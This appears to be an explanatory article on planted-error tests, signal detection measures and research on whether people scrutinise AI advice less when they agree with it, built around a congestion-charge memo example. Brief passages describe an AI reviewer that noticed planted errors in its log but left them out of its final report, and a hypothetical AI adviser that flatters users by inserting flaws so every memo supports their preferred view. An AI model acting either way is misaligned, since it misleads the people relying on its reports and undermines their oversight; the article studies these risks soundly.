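# Do evaluators miss more errors in AI advice they already agree with? Measuring detection with planted errors

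## What a planted-error test measures

A planted-error test measures how closely people check what they read. An experimenter puts a known mistake into a text, gives the text to readers without pointing the mistake out, and counts how many report it. Researchers have run such tests on reviewers for scientific journals and, more recently, on language models. They can use the same method to test whether people miss more mistakes in an AI system's advice when it agrees with what they already thought.

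Suppose two officials in one city read the same AI-written memo recommending a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter the centre at busy hours. One official favours the charge and the other opposes it. The memo assumes 40,000 paying vehicles a day, a fee of €5 and 250 charging days a year, and it puts the yearly revenue at €60 million. The correct figure is €50 million. A planted-error test measures whether supporters of the charge catch this error as often as opponents do.

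No published study appears to combine AI advice, planted errors and a record of what readers believed beforehand. Several bodies of research combine two of the three, and most of what we can conclude about the officials comes from them.

### Why plant an error

Nobody can grade the officials on their final decision. It will take years to learn whether the charge turns out well, and even then no one can compare the result with the same city over the same years without the charge. The officials may also disagree about what "well" means. So if the supporter accepts the memo, an experimenter has no grounds for calling that a mistake. But the experimenter can check the sum, because 40,000 times 5 times 250 is 50 million regardless of how the charge affects traffic.

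Researchers who plant errors also know how many they planted, so they can calculate the share a reader finds. An ordinary memo contains an unknown number of errors, so a reader who reports three may have found all of them or a tenth. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, needed a way to grade AI tools that review scientific papers. Human reviews vary too much in quality to serve as the standard, so Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. Litvak could then score each tool by the percentage it found, without needing people to agree on what a good review looks like.

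Planted errors in advice come in three main kinds:

- A factual error is a false statement about the world. The memo dates London's congestion charge to 2013, when it began in 2003.
- A logical error is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, even if the premises are true. "Every city that cut its traffic by a fifth had a charge, so a charge here will cut traffic by a fifth."
- A numerical error is a miscalculation, or a figure that conflicts with other figures in the text, such as the €60 million.

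To catch the wrong date, a reader needs outside knowledge or has to look it up, whereas the other two mistakes are visible on the page. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and found that AI reviewers were also much better at catching some kinds of error than others. In the astrophysics papers, the best system caught 91% of the numerical errors. For misreported citations, the one system required to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47%, and no other system caught more than 27%.

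The difficulty of the errors also matters, because an error that everybody or nobody catches cannot reveal a difference between the two officials. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors from subtle (a figure whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the body) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Litvak abandoned a first set of errors because the models found them too easily, and made the later set harder partly by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a key measure was calculated. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Omissions don't fit easily into the scheme above, since nothing on the page is wrong, so a test that uses them should count them separately.

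Planted errors also need to be real errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used language models to plant errors in papers and then checked a sample of 40 by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. The ambiguous ones are the bigger worry here, because an opponent of the charge may read a debatable assumption as an error where a supporter lets it pass. The test would then record a difference in detection even though neither person is clearly wrong.

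Finally, Litvak cautions that planted errors may not resemble natural ones, as do Zubeldia and colleagues. An official who finds 60% of planted errors may find far fewer of the errors that AI systems make on their own. This is less of a problem when comparing two groups on the same planted errors, because the errors are equally artificial for both groups.

### Belief, wish and trust

An evaluator is any person or model that judges a piece of advice. The evaluator's prior is what they believed about the conclusion before reading the advice. Advice is congenial to an evaluator if its conclusion supports their prior, and uncongenial if it conflicts with it. Suppose that a week before the memo arrives, the supporter puts the chance that a charge would benefit the city at 80% and the opponent puts it at 25%. Because the memo favors the charge, the same memo is congenial to the supporter and uncongenial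 to the opponent.

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that evaluators report. The false alarm rate is the share of sound passages that they report as errors. The detection gap is the hit rate on uncongenial advice minus the hit rate on congenial advice. If 60% of opponents and 40% of supporters report the revenue error, the gap is 20 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean that agreement made no difference to the hit rate, and a negative gap would mean that evaluators caught more of the errors in advice they agreed with.

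People can believe a conclusion without wanting it to be true. An official whose voters drive to work may expect a charge to succeed but hope the council drops it. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, measured belief and desire separately before the 2016 US presidential election. They asked people whom they wanted to win and who they thought would win, and recruited until about half of the sample gave different names. Of the 811 people in the analysis, 314 wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to. Each person then read polling evidence that favoured one candidate. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whichever candidate they had expected to win. The researchers found little sign that people favoured evidence just because it confirmed their forecast. If they had asked only about expectations,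 they could easily have mistaken an effect of desire for an effect of belief. However, the experiment measured changes in forecasts, and participants were not looking for mistakes.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed the influence of belief by design. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on politically charged topics such as crime and immigration. For each one they gave a number that they thought equally likely to be above or below the truth. They then received a message that the truth was above it, or below it. The message came either from a source that is always right or from one that is always wrong, and they had to judge which. Thaler's model of that judgement has three parts:

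log-odds that the source is truthful, after the message = log-odds before the message + log[P(message | truthful source) / P(message | false source)] + φ × (pull of the wish)

The first term on the right is trust in the source. The second reflects the person's belief about the subject, since someone who finds a claim likely will expect a truthful source to make it. The third is the person's wish, and φ is how much that wish sways their judgment; φ is zero for someone who follows the laws of probability. Because each person had named their own midpoint, "above" and "below" were equally likely from either source, so the second term was zero. People still rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be from the truthful source than messages that did not, a difference that belief about the subject cannot easily explain.

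Trust in the AI is separate from both belief and wish. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, distinguish confirmation bias, the general tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs, from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it is not. Both officials might show automation bias and check the memo less than they should. If they trust the AI equally, trust alone will not create a gap in how many errors they miss. But if supporters of congestion charges also trust AI more, a gap will appear that has nothing to do with the charge. Thaler's result suggests that readers who dislike a conclusion may also come to think worse of its source while they read. An experimenter therefore has to ask about trust before showing the memo, and ask about belief and wish in separate questions.

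Measuring people's attitudes to the AI also doesn't measure whether they catch its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice and distinguished skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, with or without success) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all of the studies measured reliance. That measure would be nearly useless for the two officials, because the opponent will probably reject the recommendation with or without the revenue error, and the supporter may spot the error and still think €50 million is a good reason to go ahead. Researchers have to ask them directly what is wrong with the memo.

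Even then, a miss can mean that the evaluator saw the error but didn't report it, and the hit rate alone can't distinguish this from failing to notice the error. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps a log while it reviews a paper, and reports that the system identified some planted errors in the log but left them out of the final review. An evaluator who agrees with the charge might do the same, out of politeness or because the error seems too small to mention.

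### Why hit rates alone mislead

The basic weakness of the hit rate is that an official who circles every line of the memo will "catch" every error in it. Litvak's results show that this matters in practice. Systems that made more comments tended to catch more planted errors. The tool with the fewest comments made 125 and caught 30 errors, while one setting of the model GPT-5.5 made 704 and caught 66. The same model in a setting with more reasoning made 512 comments and caught 71, so the number of comments was clearly not the only factor. But Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, and so could not say how much of any system's success came from objecting freely. Litvak writes that recall (the hit rate) can now be measured, but precision (the share of objections that are correct) cannot.

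The remedy is to count objections to sound material as well. Zubeldia and colleagues gave every reviewer a copy of each paper without planted errors and checked each reviewer's objections to it. Such a copy can still contain real mistakes, so an objection to it may be correct. They compare their work with eleven earlier systems and benchmarks, and credit only one of the eleven with a proper control of this kind.

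Signal detection theory uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to estimate separately how well an evaluator can tell flawed passages from sound ones and how readily the evaluator reports an error. The hit rate alone mixes the two. Psychologists use the theory for experiments in which an observer says on each trial whether a signal was present. Applied to the memo, the theory assumes that every passage gives the evaluator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed passages usually give more evidence than sound ones, but some sound passages look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The evaluator reports an error whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

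Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average flawed passage and the average sound one, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is where the threshold lies relative to the point halfway between those averages. A positive c means a reluctance to object, and a higher value means fewer reports. If H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

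c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas assume that evidence from flawed passages and evidence from sound ones follow bell curves of equal width.

Suppose the opponents, who disagree with the memo, report 60% of planted errors and wrongly object to 20% of sound passages. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.10 and c about 0.29. The supporters report only 40% of the errors, but the interpretation of that lower rate depends on their false-alarm rate, as the table shows for three possible groups of supporters.

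| Evaluators | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents (uncongenial advice) | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Supporters who are slower to object | 40% | 8% | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Supporters who tell flawed from sound less well | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Supporters who skip a third of the passages | 40% | 13.3% | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The detection gap is 20 points in all three cases. In the first, the supporters distinguish flawed passages from sound ones as well as the opponents do, even very slightly better, and the whole gap comes from their reluctance to object. They also make fewer groundless complaints: in a memo with twenty sound passages they would raise fewer than two on average, against the opponents' four. In the second, the supporters complain about sound passages just as often as the opponents and still miss more errors. That is a loss of discrimination.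 (The criterion rises there too, from 0.29 to 0.55, but only because c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and the midpoint moves when they draw closer together. Relative to the sound passages alone, the threshold has not moved.)

The skippers show why sensitivity and the criterion, c, need cautious interpretation. These supporters judge every passage they read exactly as the opponents do, but they read fewer passages. Their hits and false alarms both fall by a third, which produces somewhat lower sensitivity and a noticeably higher criterion. A rise in c therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone suspected an error and decided not to report it. To distinguish skipping from reluctance to report errors, an experimenter needs some record of what people looked at.

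Overall accuracy would not reveal a difference in criterion either. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example from tests of when a language model should call an outside tool. Two models had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of example), 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it most of the time, often when it should not have. They also note that a criterion calculated this way depends on the mix of examples in the test, so values of c from different tests are not comparable. Supporters and opponents among the officials should therefore judge the same passages.

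The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, and an evaluator who sees only a handful of errors will often score one or the other. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) use a common correction, replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. A single memo with a single error gives no usable d′ for either official, because estimating d′ requires many passages per person or many people.

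Studies define a hit differently, so readers need to check each study's definition. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. For Hubeny and colleagues, who asked people to judge news headlines, a hit is judging a true headline true. If "this is true" and "this is wrong" are the only two answers, switching which one counts as the response leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, because a low threshold for accepting a headline is a high threshold for objecting to it.

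Studies of political headlines and statements suggest that the reluctant supporters in the table are plausible. Hubeny and colleagues had 274 Democrats and Republicans judge 80 political headlines, and found that the criterion for accepting a headline was on average 0.66 lower when the headline suited the reader's politics, compared with a shift of 0.54 in the table's second row. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* also reports that agreement with a reader's ideology changed the readiness to call headlines true but had no credible effect on the ability to tell true from false. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, which used statements by politicians, political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and improved discernment by only about 0.08.

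However, results from headlines are weak evidence about planted errors. A person judging a headline usually has little to go on except how plausible it sounds, which is where one would expect a prior to have the most influence. The officials can multiply 40,000 by 5 by 250. Once they do, their opinion of congestion charges should hardly affect the answer, so their prior may mainly affect whether they do the calculation at all.

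## Why a detection gap might arise, and when unequal checking is rational

To report the €60 million mistake, an official has to look at the sum, see that it is wrong and say so. The hit rate is the product of three probabilities:

hit rate = P(inspect the passage) × P(recognise the error, once inspected) × P(report the error, once recognised)

Inspecting a passage means reading it to judge whether it is right, so skimming doesn't count. The values below are invented to show how a gap could arise.

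| Step | Congenial advice | Uncongenial advice | How to look for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0.50 | 0.80 | Record reading time, eye movements, use of a calculator |
| Recognise | 0.80 | 0.80 | Point to the passage and ask whether it is correct |
| Report | 0.90 | 0.95 | Ask for every doubt, however small, and compare with the errors reported unprompted |
| Hit rate | 0.36 | 0.61 | |

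The detection gap here is 25 percentage points, and nearly all of it arises because evaluators inspect congenial advice less often than uncongenial advice. If they inspected congenial advice as often, their hit rate on it would rise from 36% to 58%. Encouraging them to speak up would achieve very little, because even if they reported the errors they recognised as readily as they do for uncongenial advice, the hit rate would rise only to 38%.

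Each of the three measurements has a weakness. Time spent on a passage doesn't show that the reader was checking it. Radiologists sometimes look directly at a lung nodule in an X-ray and still fail to report it. Pointing to a passage makes people suspicious of it, so an experimenter also has to point to sound passages and count the false alarms. People asked to report every small doubt will invent some to satisfy the request.

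### Motive, search and knowledge

One reason people might inspect advice they disagree with more closely is that they want to keep their beliefs. An official who finds a fault in an unwelcome memo can dismiss the memo, but if she finds one in a memo she agrees with, she loses an argument for her own view.

But unequal checking can arise without any wish. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith proposed that an argument automatically brings to mind what the reader already believes, and that the reader deliberately searches memory for material against the argument only if it conflicts with those beliefs. They left open whether a motive to undermine the argument starts the search, so the two explanations may describe one process.

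Finally, the two sides may know different things. An opponent who has read for years about failed road charges may spot the weak assumption in a traffic forecast without trying any harder than a supporter would. Such knowledge affects recognition more than inspection, and it can also favor supporters. A supporter who has read a lot about London's scheme is more likely to know that it began in 2003, so she may catch the wrong date in a memo she agrees with. The detection gap could be negative for errors of that kind.

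These explanations predict different behaviour. On Edwards and Smith's model, people should take longer over arguments they disagree with and report more thoughts about them. If the only difference is in what people have stored in memory, they should come up with about as much material in response to either argument, most of it favouring their own side, though it is unclear what this implies for reading time. Edwards and Smith interpret the psychologist Ziva Kunda's account as predicting no difference in time or in the number of thoughts, because people search memory for support for their own view whichever argument they are reading.

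Longer reading times would therefore be evidence that evaluators had searched, but they wouldn't show whether evaluators did so because they wanted a particular conclusion, or whether searching helped them find planted errors. An opponent of a charge can spend ten minutes recalling how it hurts shopkeepers and never check the revenue sum.

### A Bayesian reason to check one side harder

So far this may sound like a catalogue of ways to be biased. But it may be reasonable to check uncongenial advice harder, and to suspect it more in the first place. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and he considered such judgments from a Bayesian point of view, which asks what the laws of probability permit. An example with invented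 numbers shows how a defence of this kind can work. It needs four premises:

- The official's prior is reasonable. She is 80% confident that a congestion charge would benefit the city, and her evidence justifies that figure.
- Some analyses are flawed. She puts the share at 30%.
- Flaws affect conclusions. Sound analyses reach the truth 90% of the time and flawed ones 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.
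- Checking takes time that she could use for something else.

Out of 1,000 analyses, she expects 700 to be sound and 300 to be flawed, with 150 of the flawed ones favouring the charge and 150 opposing it. She puts the chance that a sound analysis favours the charge at 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so she expects 518 sound analyses in favour and 182 against. She therefore expects flaws in 150 of the 668 analyses that agree with her (22%) and 150 of the 332 that disagree (45%). This gives her good reason to expect about twice the rate of flaws in the analyses she disagrees with.

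Whether she should act on this depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a check takes 30 minutes and always finds the flaw if there is one, and each flaw she finds saves 100 minutes of trouble later. A check then saves an average of 22 minutes of later trouble on a congenial analysis and 45 on an uncongenial one, so she should check only the uncongenial one. If a check took 10 minutes she should check both, and if it took an hour she should check neither. Multiplying three numbers takes seconds, so the difference in base rates does little to justify missing the revenue error.

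She has another reason to concentrate on uncongenial analyses, because checking them is more likely to change her mind. An unchecked congenial analysis raises her confidence from 80% to 93%. If she checks it and finds a flaw, she returns to 80% and still favours the charge. An unchecked uncongenial analysis lowers her confidence to 53%, and a check will move it either up to 80% or down to 31%. If all she needs to decide is whether to support the charge, only the check on the uncongenial analysis could change her decision.

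The third premise limits the defence to errors that make a false conclusion more likely. A wrong date for London's charge, for example, has no bearing on whether a charge would work elsewhere. If such errors are equally common in analyses that reach the right conclusion and those that don't, the official should expect them at the same rate on both sides.

It also doesn't allow her to ignore what she dislikes. She has to drop from 80% to 53% when she reads the uncongenial analysis, before she checks anything. If she says "that's probably flawed" and stays at 80%, she has used her prior to dismiss evidence that should have lowered her confidence.

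### Kelly on flaws found through disagreement

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly uses a story about Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, to distinguish dismissing an argument from checking it. Cebes is confident that people do not have immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, and he doesn't look for it. In the other, the same suspicion makes him study the argument until he finds a subtle equivocation, a term that changes meaning partway through. Kelly thinks the second Cebes is entitled to reject the argument. The equivocation is real, and it would count just as much against the argument if a believer in immortality had found it.

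The same holds for planted errors. An opponent who reports that the revenue should be €50 million is right, even if he only did the sum because he disliked the memo. Any fault in unequal checking must therefore lie in the errors that the memo's supporters miss.

Kelly doesn't think people have to check both sides equally. In his view, how long someone should spend on an argument is a practical question that can depend on whether they have a flight to catch, while how confident they should be depends on the evidence. He also points out that scientists put far more effort into explaining observations that clash with an accepted theory than into finding new explanations for ones that fit it. He doesn't think this makes them unreasonable, and he sees no obvious reason to hold individuals to a stricter rule.

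Kelly does reject a more generous view, which he attributes to the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, that people may give more credit to studies that fit their beliefs if those beliefs were well founded to begin with. He objects that a person's final belief would then depend on which study they saw first, and the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. The official in the example avoids this problem if she follows the arithmetic, because one unchecked analysis on each side leaves her at 80% in either order.

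Unequal checking seems to fail the test, because someone who reads a supporting study first will then look harder for flaws in the opposing one. Kelly replies that people who check differently end up with different evidence. One knows about a flaw the other never noticed, so they can reasonably disagree even though they have read the same studies.

This reply has a condition, since Kelly says that people who know they check unequally should become less confident, to make up for evidence that is skewed towards what they already thought. An official who has audited only the memos she disliked can't treat the absence of known errors in the others as evidence that they are sound.

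### Dorst on knowing that you check unequally

Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that unequal checking can be rational even for people who know they do it. On the usual Bayesian view, nobody can expect a search for flaws to move their opinion in a particular direction. If finding a flaw would lower their confidence in a claim, finding none must raise it, and the two changes cancel out on average.

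Dorst denies that they balance, because finding nothing is harder to interpret. A reader who finds a flaw knows what to think, but one who finds none may have read a sound study or may have missed the problem. He compares this to being asked whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. Anyone who finds a word has the answer, but someone who doesn't is still unsure whether there is one.

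In one of Dorst's examples, a reader is 25% confident of a claim and scrutinises a study that supports it. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the study contains a flaw, and a 50% chance that she will find the flaw if there is one. If she finds nothing, her confidence that there is a flaw should, in Dorst's model, be one third when the study is sound and two thirds when she has missed a flaw, but she can't be sure which case she is in. Averaged over all the possibilities, including that she finds a flaw, her confidence that the study is flawed rises from 50% to 58%, and her confidence in the claim falls from 25% to about 24%.

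Tiny shifts like this accumulate. Dorst simulated two groups of agents who all began at 50% and always scrutinised whichever study they expected would make their beliefs more accurate. One group was better at finding flaws in studies on one side of the question and the other was better with studies on the other side, and the groups' opinions moved steadily apart.

Much of this depends on the two-thirds figure. One could object that a reader who found nothing has the same evidence whether or not there was a flaw, so her confidence in a flaw should be one third in both cases. Her expected confidence would then stay at 50%, and the drift would disappear. Dorst's conclusion requires that a flaw can affect what it is rational for the reader to believe even if she did not consciously find it.

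Another part of his argument doesn't need this premise. Dorst says people are better at finding flaws in evidence against their beliefs, partly because becoming convinced of something involves learning how to answer the arguments against it. If so, an evaluator with limited time should focus on evidence against her beliefs, where she is more likely to find flaws, even if she thinks flaws are equally common in evidence that supports them.

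Dorst also concedes that someone choosing a policy for a lifetime would expect to be more accurate by scrutinising both sides evenly, even though uneven scrutiny looks better at each step. A city council setting rules for how its staff review AI memos is choosing a policy, so this concession matters more for the council than the defence of uneven scrutiny does.

### When the prior is wrong, or the adviser has learned to agree

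Suppose the charge would in fact harm the city. With the same rates as before, 78% of analyses will oppose it, and 19% of those will be flawed. Of the few that favour it, 68% will be flawed. The supporter still expects flaws in 45% of opposing analyses and 22% of favourable ones, so she spends her time checking the opposing analyses, which are mostly sound, and accepts the mostly flawed favourable ones unchecked. This makes her less likely to discover that she is wrong about the charge.

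She could still notice that something is wrong, because she expected to find flaws in nearly half of the uncongenial analyses and finds them in fewer than one in five. That should make her doubt her prior, but only if she keeps count and treats a failed search as evidence against her view. If she concludes each time that the flaw must be very well hidden, she learns no more from a failed search than the Cebes who doesn't bother to look.

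The defence also assumes that the adviser reaches its conclusions independently of hers. Under that assumption, agreement is a sign of accuracy, as Jaquiery and Yeung explain in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. Suppose she answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. She can therefore pick out the better adviser without learning the right answers. But an adviser that simply repeats her opinion will agree every time, so it will look like the best of the three even though it is right only 70% of the time.

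Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments with 360 participants, who judged which of two boxes contained more dots or whether historical events happened before or after a given date. Computer-generated advisers offered answers, and participants later chose which adviser to consult. People who never learned the right answers tended to choose advisers who often agreed with them. Given a choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, people who got feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of those without feedback varied widely. The officials won't get feedback for years either. However, the experiments measured which advisers people chose, not how closely they checked the advice.

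An adviser that has learned to agree with its user does more damage if the user follows the Bayesian policy than if the user checks at random. In the example of 1,000 analyses, an AI system might always deliver the conclusion the official prefers, introducing a flaw whenever sound analysis would oppose it. The 518 sound analyses that favour the charge would stay the same. The 182 sound ones that oppose it would be replaced by flawed ones that favour it, and the 300 that were already flawed would all favour it too. The official would expect 22% of the advice to be flawed when 48% is, and she would check none of it because all of it supports the conclusion she prefers.

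Her confidence also grows from 80% to 98% after two memos if she treats each as independent evidence, even though the system would have endorsed the charge whatever the facts. At 98%, she expects 65% of analyses that disagree with her to be flawed, up from 45%. When a human colleague later gives her a sound report against the charge, she will be more suspicious of it from the start than she would have been before consulting the AI.

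### Announcing equal error rates

The Bayesian defence depends on officials expecting more flaws in advice they disagree with. An experimenter can test it by planting errors at the same rate in memos for and against the charge and telling the officials so. The figures of 22% and 45% then no longer apply, and the officials have no base-rate reason to check one memo harder than the other. If the gap falls from 25 points to 10 after the announcement, different expectations about flaws plausibly account for the 15-point drop.

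Announcing that error rates are equal also tells people that there are planted errors, which makes them check everything more. The experimenter should therefore tell the comparison group that there are errors, but not that the rates are equal. The officials also have to believe the announcement, which the experimenter can check by asking them to guess the number of errors in each memo before they read it. The announcement has to cover every error that earns credit, because an opponent may accept that the planted errors are evenly spread and still expect the pro-charge memo to contain more unplanted ones.

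Even when both memos have the same error rate, an official deciding how to vote still learns more by checking the one that might change her vote. Paying officials for each error they find, in either memo, would give them a reason to search both.

A gap that remains after all this could still come from unequal knowledge. Dorst would expect such a gap, because he argues that people are better at finding flaws in evidence against their views, even when flaws are no more common there. The experimenter can reduce this problem by using arithmetic errors, which require no knowledge of congestion charges, and by showing both groups the flawed passages afterwards to check whether they recognise the errors equally well.

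If they do, and supporters still inspect less of the pro-charge memo, the most likely explanations are motive and habit. According to Kelly, people naturally give extra thought to whatever violates their expectations unless they deliberately try to be even-handed. An official could keep doing this out of habit after hearing that the rates are equal, even if she has no wish to protect her view. The effect of motive should depend on how much she wants the charge to succeed, so studying officials who expect it to work but hope it fails would help distinguish motive from habit.

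## Experiments on how people scrutinise arguments they dislike

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people are harder on arguments they disagree with. They have mostly measured how readers rate an argument's strength, how long they spend reading it and what objections they raise. None of these measures is a hit rate, but reading time is a rough guide to whether people inspected an argument, and objections are a rough guide to what they recognised and reported. Ratings are the hardest to interpret, because readers may mark an argument down simply for reaching a conclusion they reject.

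### The death-penalty studies

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each read about two supposed studies of whether it deters murder, one suggesting that it does and the other that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and they preferred its procedures as well as its results. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for rating evidence as stronger when it supports one's existing belief.

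Lord and colleagues followed each study with criticisms of it and replies to those criticisms, so the students did not have to find any faults themselves. Both sides read the same criticisms and still disagreed about how good the studies were. This is like an official seeing that the memo overstates the revenue and deciding that it hardly matters. It is weaker evidence about whether she would have noticed the mistake on her own.

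The study is best known for a different claim, that reading mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart. Later research has supported that claim less well than the result about ratings. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, point out that Lord and colleagues asked students whether their views had become more extreme, instead of measuring the views before and after. Several later studies that measured views directly found no polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation does occur, but infrequently. Taber and Lodge did find it with before-and-after measures, mainly among people who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue.

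Later studies have replicated biased assimilation itself. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found a substantial effect in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's findings before showing them the report. People rated the study's methods more highly when it found what they had expected. Biased assimilation is the more relevant result for planted errors, because an official can overlook a mistake without her opinion of the charge becoming more extreme.

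### What readers do with the extra time

Edwards and Smith's model has four assumptions. The first two, described earlier, are that readers automatically recall what they believe and then deliberately search memory if the argument conflicts with it. The third is that this search can turn up stored beliefs and arguments against the premises or the conclusion. The fourth is that readers judge the argument's strength by combining what they find with other considerations.

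Psychologists use the term "disconfirmation bias" for the tendency to search harder for faults in arguments that contradict one's prior beliefs. None of the four assumptions involves the reader going back to check the text.

To test the model, Edwards and Smith chose seven issues on which students at the University of Michigan were about evenly split. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read 14 arguments, one for each side of each issue. Every argument had a single premise and a conclusion, such as that the death penalty should be abolished because it might be imposed on innocent people. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and reminded them that this was different from agreeing with it. A computer timed their reading.

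Students rated arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as those they agreed with, and took significantly longer to read them, on five issues: the death penalty, hitting children, hiring quotas for minorities, parental consent for abortion and adoption by gay couples. Neither difference was significant for the execution of murderers under 16 or for random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggest this is because students knew less about those two issues and had less motive to argue about them.

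The extra reading time was a matter of seconds, since an argument took about 12 seconds to read on average. Familiarity could also explain it, because people may read familiar arguments faster and are likely to be more familiar with their own side's. Edwards and Smith had no separate measure of familiarity. They reply that students who read for longer also tended to list more thoughts, which suggests that these students were doing more than decoding unfamiliar sentences.

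The thoughts came from a second task, in which each student saw one conclusion per issue, without its premise, and had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind. When students disagreed with the conclusion, they wrote more, significantly so on three issues, and produced more objections on five. This counts against the two rival accounts described earlier, which predicted equal amounts of material for both sides. But the students were objecting to a conclusion, so someone could list many good reasons to keep the death penalty without remembering the argument against it.

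In their second experiment, Edwards and Smith studied emotion. They gave 212 students at Brown University a 14-question survey of what they knew and believed about the death penalty, and invited back those with middling knowledge scores and a clear opinion. The 85 who took part all read the argument about innocent people. Those who disagreed with it listed about four objections on average, compared with about one for those who agreed. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings listed more objections and rated the argument even lower than the rest did.

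They also repeated themselves more, although the instructions asked for distinct thoughts. In the first experiment, one student who objected to a ban on adoption by gay couples wrote that these couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and money. Edwards and Smith think it can be reasonable to search harder for faults in an argument whose conclusion seems unlikely, but they don't defend counting the same objection twice. Scoring the two officials by the number of distinct planted errors each identified, rather than by the length of their complaints, would avoid rewarding this kind of repetition.

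By matching people on knowledge, Edwards and Smith meant to rule out the possibility that one side simply knew more. The matching does make that unlikely, but a test score shows how much people know and not which facts they know, so the two sides could still have had different objections ready. (The second experiment also adds nothing on reading time. Edwards and Smith ran it on paper and timed nobody, although their discussion refers to reading-time differences in it.)

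### Who scrutinises most

Taber and Lodge suspected that one-line arguments were too bland to provoke much bias, so they took theirs from the publications of political parties and campaign groups, including the National Rifle Association and the NAACP, and edited them to similar length and complexity. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, each person rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside, and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

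On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer reading arguments they disagreed with, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). But students who did well on a 17-question test of political knowledge, and students with strong opinions, spent 4 to 7 seconds longer on these arguments, an increase of 25% to 50%. Students with little political knowledge and weak opinions spent longer on arguments they agreed with.

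Ratings followed a similar pattern. The most knowledgeable and the most committed students clearly favoured their own side's arguments, while the least knowledgeable and least committed mostly showed little or no preference. If detection works the same way, a test on members of the public could understate the gap among officials who have worked on congestion charges for years. But detection might differ, because people who know more may be better at catching errors in any memo, including one they like.

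In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge also asked students for their thoughts on four of the arguments. These responses are a little closer to error detection than reactions to bare conclusions are. Students wrote far more about arguments that went against their views, and nearly all of it was hostile. The researchers sorted the comments into expressions of feeling, new facts or arguments, and remarks about the evidence or its source. Only a remark about the evidence could amount to catching a mistake. Many students simply wrote that they disliked the argument or its conclusion.

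In another task, students could choose eight of sixteen arguments to read, each labelled with the group that had made it. The most knowledgeable students took 70–75% of theirs from their own side, but spent over five seconds longer on each opposing argument they opened than on each congenial one. Outside a laboratory, some errors in congenial advice may get through because people read so much more of it. A planted-error test in which both officials receive the same memo cannot detect this effect.

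### General impressions and specific judgements

Koehler tested advanced graduate students in the sciences in one study and practising scientists in another. Both groups showed the preference mentioned earlier for reports that agreed with their views, although scientists might be expected to do better than undergraduates because judging evidence is part of their job.
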